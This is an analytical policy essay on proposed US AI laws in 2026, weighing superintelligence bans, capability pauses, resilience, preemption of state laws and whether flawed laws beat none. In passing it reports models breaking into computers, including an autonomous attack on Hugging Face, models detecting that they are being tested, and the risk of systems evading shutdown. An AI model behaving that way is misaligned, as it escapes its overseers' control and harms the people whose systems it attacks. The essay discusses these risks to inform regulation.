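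Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Much of the trouble comes from the word "match", because current models match skilled people at programming, mathematics and many kinds of office work, and a court could well call that a broad range. The definition based on disempowerment avoids this problem, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. A regulator would have to infer that ability from narrower ones, such as evading shutdown or breaking into computers, and some existing models have already broken into computers.

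Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill's supporters include staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would accept an AI agency and perhaps a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. A pause with published conditions for ending it seems easier to defend than a permanent ban, because the case for stopping depends on how little anyone now knows about controlling these systems.

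### The case for limits

Supporters mainly argue that the risks are growing faster than the means of checking them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. At the new rate of 0.156 a year, it would fall by 0.23 in the 18 months that most of the SAFE draft's measures would take to start. That is as much as it fell from GPT-3.5 to the models that began resolving open mathematics problems. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration may be partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tests on a small amount of text.

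Pachocki expects the main methods of auditing models to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to detect more often that they are being tested. Licensing tests also cover only the dangers their designers have thought of. A limit on general capability gives some protection against dangers they haven't thought of, and this is probably the best reason to consider one in addition to approving individual models.

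### Rivals, lost benefits and concentrated power

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states could then build powerful AI first. By Amodei's estimate, American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a waiting period, like a slow licensing review, would use up part of the lead. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions and that the United States can slow China in other ways, such as chip controls.

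Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than any American lead would last. The United States should therefore, in Lifland's view, pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming slowly only if China proves determined to race. If the United States says in advance that it will resume should talks fail, China has a reason to wait, but the United States could lose its lead altogether if it promises never to resume. A short pause with a fixed date for review would risk less.

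Limits also delay benefits such as new medical treatments, which could then arrive too late for some patients. But existing models would remain available under every proposal except, perhaps, a broadly interpreted ban on superintelligence. Hospitals and laboratories still use only a small part of what these models can do, so a delay of a few months would probably do much less harm than one might expect from the speed of recent progress.

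How a limit affects the concentration of power depends on who sets it. If today's leading companies write the rules together, they can protect themselves from newcomers, though competition law may forbid such an agreement. OpenAI argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. A government cap that applies only to the biggest spenders, like SB 27's, would let smaller companies catch up. But it would also give officials considerable control over a major industry, which carries the same danger of political abuse as licensing.

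### Resilience instead of limits

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan start from a different forecast in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They accept that AI is transformative, will keep improving quickly and could automate AI research, but they do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. They see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and expect human and organisational change to determine how fast AI affects society. They therefore want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

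Resilience includes repairing software quickly, keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack and detecting outbreaks early. These defences don't require agreement on how to measure capability, and they work against stolen and foreign models as well as licensed American ones. But the proposal depends on the forecast of AI progress. If AI research speeds up sharply, attackers could gain new abilities faster than a public health agency can hire staff, and better hospitals would not restore control over a system that people could no longer shut down. Building resilience would then require the extra months that a limit can provide, and a government that imposed a limit without strengthening its defences would waste much of that time.

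## Whether an imperfect law is better than none

Legislators usually have to choose between passing a flawed law now and going without one in the hope that a better one may pass later. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced that choice in 2024 and vetoed a strict bill on frontier models. Members of Congress faced it in June 2026, when a bipartisan draft proposed federal audits of AI developers in exchange for a freeze on state laws.

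### A rule for the choice

A flawed law is worth passing if:

Tb − c + (p1 − p0)B > 0

- T is the number of years until a better law could replace it.
- b is the flawed law's yearly benefit, compared with whatever would happen without it.
- c is its total cost over those years.
- B is the value of the better law.
- p1 is the chance of getting the better law if the flawed one passes, and p0 is the chance if it doesn't.

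Suppose T = 3, b = 2, c = 1 and B = 20. The flawed law then brings a net benefit of 3 × 2 − 1 = 5 before a better law could arrive. Since 5 is a quarter of 20, passing the flawed law is right unless doing so cuts the chance of a better one by more than 25 percentage points, for instance from 60 percent to below 35 percent.

Nobody can measure these quantities, and the units are arbitrary. The rule also assumes that the better law would arrive at the same time either way. The rule is still useful because people who argue about flawed laws are often thinking of different terms. One person may think a law would do little good (a small b), while another may think it would do some good but lead Congress to consider the subject closed (a low p1).

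### Arguments for passing a flawed law

A law can create an agency that a better law would need anyway. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI argues that if advanced AI comes to threaten national security, only the federal government will have the staff and resources to regulate it, and that the government cannot acquire the expertise in a few months. Starting early raises p1, because Congress can more easily give new powers to an existing agency. It also raises B, because trained staff would get more out of the better law. Bullock concedes that the Commerce Secretary has seemed sceptical of AI safety concerns, so the agency might do little at first, but a later administration could still use the agency's powers.

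Audits and incident reports would also give legislators evidence for writing the next law. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation makes this point in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a collection of endorsements for the bill that followed the June draft. Anton Leicht doubts that countries without a frontier developer can do much about models, but in the same collection he calls the American bill "actually worth going for", partly because outside evaluation would quickly build government capacity.

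A law also sets a minimum standard. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, complains that developers lack clear legal obligations and federal agencies lack formal direction. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws. The minimum may be very low, however. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones safety framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

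Bullock also thinks Congress should establish the "statutory bones" of oversight now, so that a later government can strengthen it when the political mood changes. Amending a law is usually easier than creating one, because the definitions are settled and companies have already paid for much of the compliance work. This raises p1. But legislators can also amend a law to weaken it, and the EU postponed many of its high-risk duties before they applied.

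If Congress passes no statute, Bullock expects the White House and the security agencies to keep handling dangerous models case by case, as they did in June. If that is the alternative, even a mediocre statute has a fairly large b, because companies would at least know the rules.

### Arguments against

An imperfect law can create false assurance, a harm that doesn't appear in company accounts. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. False assurance raises c if people take risks they would otherwise have avoided. It also lowers p1, because voters who think the problem is solved stop asking for a solution.

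A flawed law can also entrench large companies. The leaders of two American unions, for teachers and for flight attendants, called the June draft a giveaway to "a handful of trillion-dollar companies", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that the draft would let big technology companies shape enforcement through the courts. Most of these bills exempt small developers, so the burden on new competitors, which counts towards c, is probably small. The effect on p1 seems more serious, because companies that have adapted to a weak law have a reason to defend it, and the largest can afford the most lobbyists.

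Rules also become outdated. Newsom wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology", and a fixed compute threshold does not. In the example, if b starts at 2 and falls by 30 percent a year, the law's total benefit over three years is 4.4 instead of 6. The law is then worth passing only if it reduces the chance of a better law by less than 17 percentage points.

Passing a law uses up political will, which lowers p1. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who was helping write his party's AI plans, made a related argument about p0 in March 2026. He thought Democrats should wait until after the midterm elections, when they might have more leverage, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *The bull and bear cases for AI framework* (2026). The same article gives the opposite argument, that Republicans might make concessions in 2026 that they would refuse once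 they had lost the House. Both arguments were reasonable in March.

The most widely supported objection is to preemption, in which a federal law removes the states' power to legislate on the same matter. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the present floor into a ceiling (quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Preemption reduces b by the value of the lost state laws, and it reduces p1 because a better law might have come from a state.

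### SB 1047 and SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. The vetoed bill, AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), differs from SB 53 on almost every point that matters to developers.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute | Above 10^26 operations; main duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
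| Safety standard | No release or ordinary use if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties | The developer follows its own framework |
| Full shutdown | The developer must be able to do it promptly | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Optional |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
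| New thresholds | A state agency sets them every year from 2027 | A state agency advises the legislature |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $200 million on training compute could have faced a penalty of $20 million for a first serious violation and $60 million for a later one. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. According to experts cited by CSIS, even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

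Newsom's stated reasons only partly explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. He objected that SB 1047 singled out the most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53 does both too, and its revenue test makes it even narrower. If false assurance had been the decisive objection, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. He also wanted a law based on evidence, and SB 53 was better prepared in this respect because it followed a June 2025 report by experts he had convened after the veto.

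The lighter burden on companies probably explains more. CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals failed while those closer to industry practice became law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments made to SB 53 to address opposition removed a requirement for audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections.

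After the veto of SB 1047, California waited a year and passed a weaker law, SB 53. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation had co-sponsored SB 1047, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement released by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The break-ins of summer 2026 give that view some support. Because nobody was hurt, SB 53 probably didn't require a report of the attack on Hugging Face. SB 1047 would have required one whenever a model acted on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack increased that risk, but the absence of injuries wouldn't have been enough to avoid reporting it.

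On the other hand, SB 53 may have spread more easily to New York, Illinois and the federal draft of June 2026 because it was milder. Illinois also restored the compulsory audits that California had dropped, which is the best evidence in AI law so far that a weak first law can lead to a stronger one. But Illinois's legislators voted in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. They might have wanted audits even without SB 53.

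It is also impossible to know what SB 1047 would have led to. An early version of New York's bill used the same compute and cost thresholds, so a strict Californian law might have encouraged other states to adopt similar rules. It might also have provoked Congress to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The margin might have been smaller if companies had already been paying for SB 1047's audits.

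### The preemption bargain

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have made the largest developers hire a licensed auditor within a year and every six months after that. It would also have authorised $100 million a year for the federal agency that would license the auditors. In return, it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

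A single set of rules appealed to companies. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that President Trump had demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. Knapp thinks the state laws on frontier models were already becoming a national standard.

Trahan argued that her plan would reshape the states' power without removing it, since they could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). But development and deployment are hard to separate. If a state forbids chatbots to have sexual conversations with children, and a company can comply only by retraining its model, then a law written to govern deployment in effect regulates development.

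Bullock thinks courts would look at a state law's effect. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain meat because in practice it regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, Bullock expected the draft to override California's AB 2013 on training data, a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly several states' laws on chatbots and children. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* (2026), a reply to Bullock, raises the concern that preemption has become a litmus test just when Congress has more room than ever to make a deal.

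The decision rule shows why preemption matters so much. Suppose the federal law would add 2 a year if state laws stayed in force, but replacing them would remove protections worth 1.5 a year. Then the law's yearly benefit, b, is only 0.5. Over three years it brings 1.5 and costs 1, for a net benefit of 0.5, so it is worth passing only if it cuts the chance of a better law by less than 2.5 points. If preemption also starts a year before the federal duties do, the first year brings a loss of 1.5, and the three-year total before costs falls to −0.5. After subtracting the cost of 1, the law is worth passing only if it raises the chance of a better law by more than 7.5 points.

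Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its preemption made it harmful overall. More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the two parties, asked Congress to remove the freeze. The texts then changed considerably over six months.

| Date | Proposal | State laws | Power to block models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Moratorium, rejected by the Senate | Broad freeze for ten years | No |
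| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, draft | Three-year freeze on laws about model development | No |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Narrower preemption, but immediate and permanent | In emergencies |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Federal law overrides state AI laws | Yes, with appeal to a federal court |
| December 2026 | SAFE draft, MONITOR Act, revised FRONTIER Act | Stronger state laws remain | Yes |

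The change was uneven. Stan reports that the Senate draft combined the power to block models with a new attempt to override state laws. The July bill covered fewer state laws than the June draft but dropped the three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the states would have lost their powers at once, while the market for auditors would have taken years to develop. By December, none of the three leading bills would override state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

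Those who rejected the June bargain therefore got better texts by waiting, though none has become law. They have lost little so far, because no audit would have been due until June 2027 even if Congress had passed the draft the day it appeared. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. A bill that passes Congress still needs President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. If nothing passes in 2027 either, the loss from refusing the bargain will look much larger.

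Patience was only one of the causes. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere became public in July. Democrats then won control of Congress, starting in January, and Axios had predicted that a Democratic House would make fewer concessions on preemption. Lieu's bet on the midterms seems to have worked, at least judging by what Democrats now dare to propose, but it could easily have failed.

The June draft probably helped too. Its sponsors published it to invite criticism and revised it within seven weeks. Bullock, who had found the draft harmful on balance, called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Legislators learned much of what they would have learned from a flawed law, without locking any rules in place. But the case is weak evidence about flawed laws, because Congress was never close to passing the draft. According to Bullock, neither sponsor appeared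 to have the support of their party's leaders.

### Weak first laws in other fields

American laws on older hazards have had more time to improve. Drug regulation began in 1906 with a law that banned mislabelled and adulterated medicines but did not require companies to test medicines for safety. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid. The 1906 law allowed the FDA to seize it only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. FDA inspectors tracked down most of the supply, which prevented many more deaths. Congress passed a stricter law the next year.

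Congress's first air pollution law, in 1955, only funded research. Binding national standards followed in 1970. Congress took 40 years to substantially strengthen its 1976 chemicals law, which had left about 62,000 existing substances on the market without requiring tests. By 2016, many companies wanted a new federal law because states had begun to write their own.

Preemption made a large difference in two other fields. In December 2003, about two weeks before a California law on junk email was due to take effect, Congress replaced it with a less strict federal law. The California law would have required companies to get the recipient's consent before sending advertising, whereas the federal law lets them send it until the recipient objects. Congress has not significantly strengthened the federal law since.

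Cigarette regulation went differently because the preemption had an end date. A 1965 law required a mild health warning on packets and, until July 1969, barred states and federal agencies from requiring warnings in advertisements. As that date approached, the federal broadcasting regulator proposed banning cigarette advertising on radio and television. Congress had to return to the subject, and in 1970 it passed the ban itself and required a stronger warning. But it also permanently barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds.

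These are well-known cases and not a representative sample. Four of the five weak laws became stronger, but it took between 5 and 40 years, and usually a disaster, a deadline or pressure from the states. None of the cases shows that the weak law caused the improvement, since the same disaster might have produced a strong law even if there had been no earlier law.

If a better law is 15 years away, a flawed law with a constant yearly benefit b of 2 produces 30 in the meantime, more than the better law's total value of 20. The flawed law would be worth passing even if it destroyed any chance of improvement. But AI rules age quickly. If b falls by 30 percent a year, the total over 15 years is only 6.6, slightly more than a constant b of 2 produces in three years. An AI law therefore can't be justified by how long it will last unless somebody keeps it up to date.

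### The theory of the second best

Enacting only part of a good law may do no good, although the calculation so far depends on its doing some. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). An economy reaches its best outcome only if several conditions hold. If one cannot be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy, and meeting more of them can make things worse. A common example is a monopoly that pollutes. It produces less than competing companies would, so breaking it up without limiting pollution can make the air dirtier.

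Something similar could happen with a law that covers released models but not those a developer uses internally. In the invented figures below, a strict rule on release halves the harm from released models, but developers respond by keeping more of their work inside the company, where nobody else examines it.

| Rule | Harm from released models | Harm from internal use | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
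| No law | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Strict rule, release only | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Mild rule, release only | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Strict rules on both | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

A strict rule on both release and internal use is best. But if legislators can't regulate internal use, a strict rule on release is worse than no law, and a mild one is slightly better than no law. In the decision rule, b is then −1 for the strict release rule and 0.5 for the mild one.

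Lipsey and Lancaster's result removes the presumption that partial measures help, but it doesn't show that they usually fail, so it gives no general reason to wait for a complete law. Legislators have to ask where a developer would move its activity to avoid each duty. Some duties are hard to avoid this way. A developer that has to protect its weights from theft, for example, can't easily shift that risk elsewhere, so a law that required only this would still be useful.

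### Features that make a flawed law safer

The most valuable safeguard is to leave state laws in place. No state protections are then lost when the federal law starts, and states can improve on the law if Congress doesn't. If the federal bill can't win a majority without some preemption, Congress can still limit the damage. Bullock would accept federal audits, transparency duties and incident reports replacing only the state rules on the same subjects. AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing quoted by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, wants state laws to remain until their federal replacements are ready. Congress could also make the preemption lapse if a court strikes down the federal duties.

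Car emissions law is a useful precedent. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new cars but let California apply for permission to set stricter ones, and it later allowed other states to adopt California's. Carmakers faced at most two sets of rules instead of 50. The arrangement lasted more than half a century, until Congress revoked several of California's permissions in 2025. A similar exception for AI would leave one state free to experiment, and California already has the most experience.

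A regulator should be able to update the rules without a new law, because updates slow the decline in b. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute thresholds every year. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed only increases, so it would have been much less useful for this purpose. Courts have become sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into vague statutes, so Congress would have to say clearly what the regulator may change.

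Review dates help keep p1 from falling, because they bring the legislature back to the subject. The date should end the preemption, not the developers' duties. When a whole law expires, an unrelated dispute can block its renewal. Roll Call reports that objections to a federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal of a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. If only the preemption expires, companies that want uniform rules have to persuade Congress to act, and the public keeps its protection in the meantime.

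Finally, the law needs money for enforcement. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said of the June draft that without federal staff "it's just words on paper", according to the Washington Examiner. The draft's $100 million a year would pay for more than 300 people at $300,000 each, including overheads, or over twice the staff the EU's AI Office had in June. But the draft only authorises the money, and Congress would have to vote the funds every year. A law could reduce its dependence on those votes by charging frontier developers a fee, as the FDA does with drug companies.

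It also helps if more than one authority can enforce the law. Under the June draft, state attorneys general could seek penalties, but the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own. Without that clause, a state could still act when the federal regulator had run out of money or lost interest.
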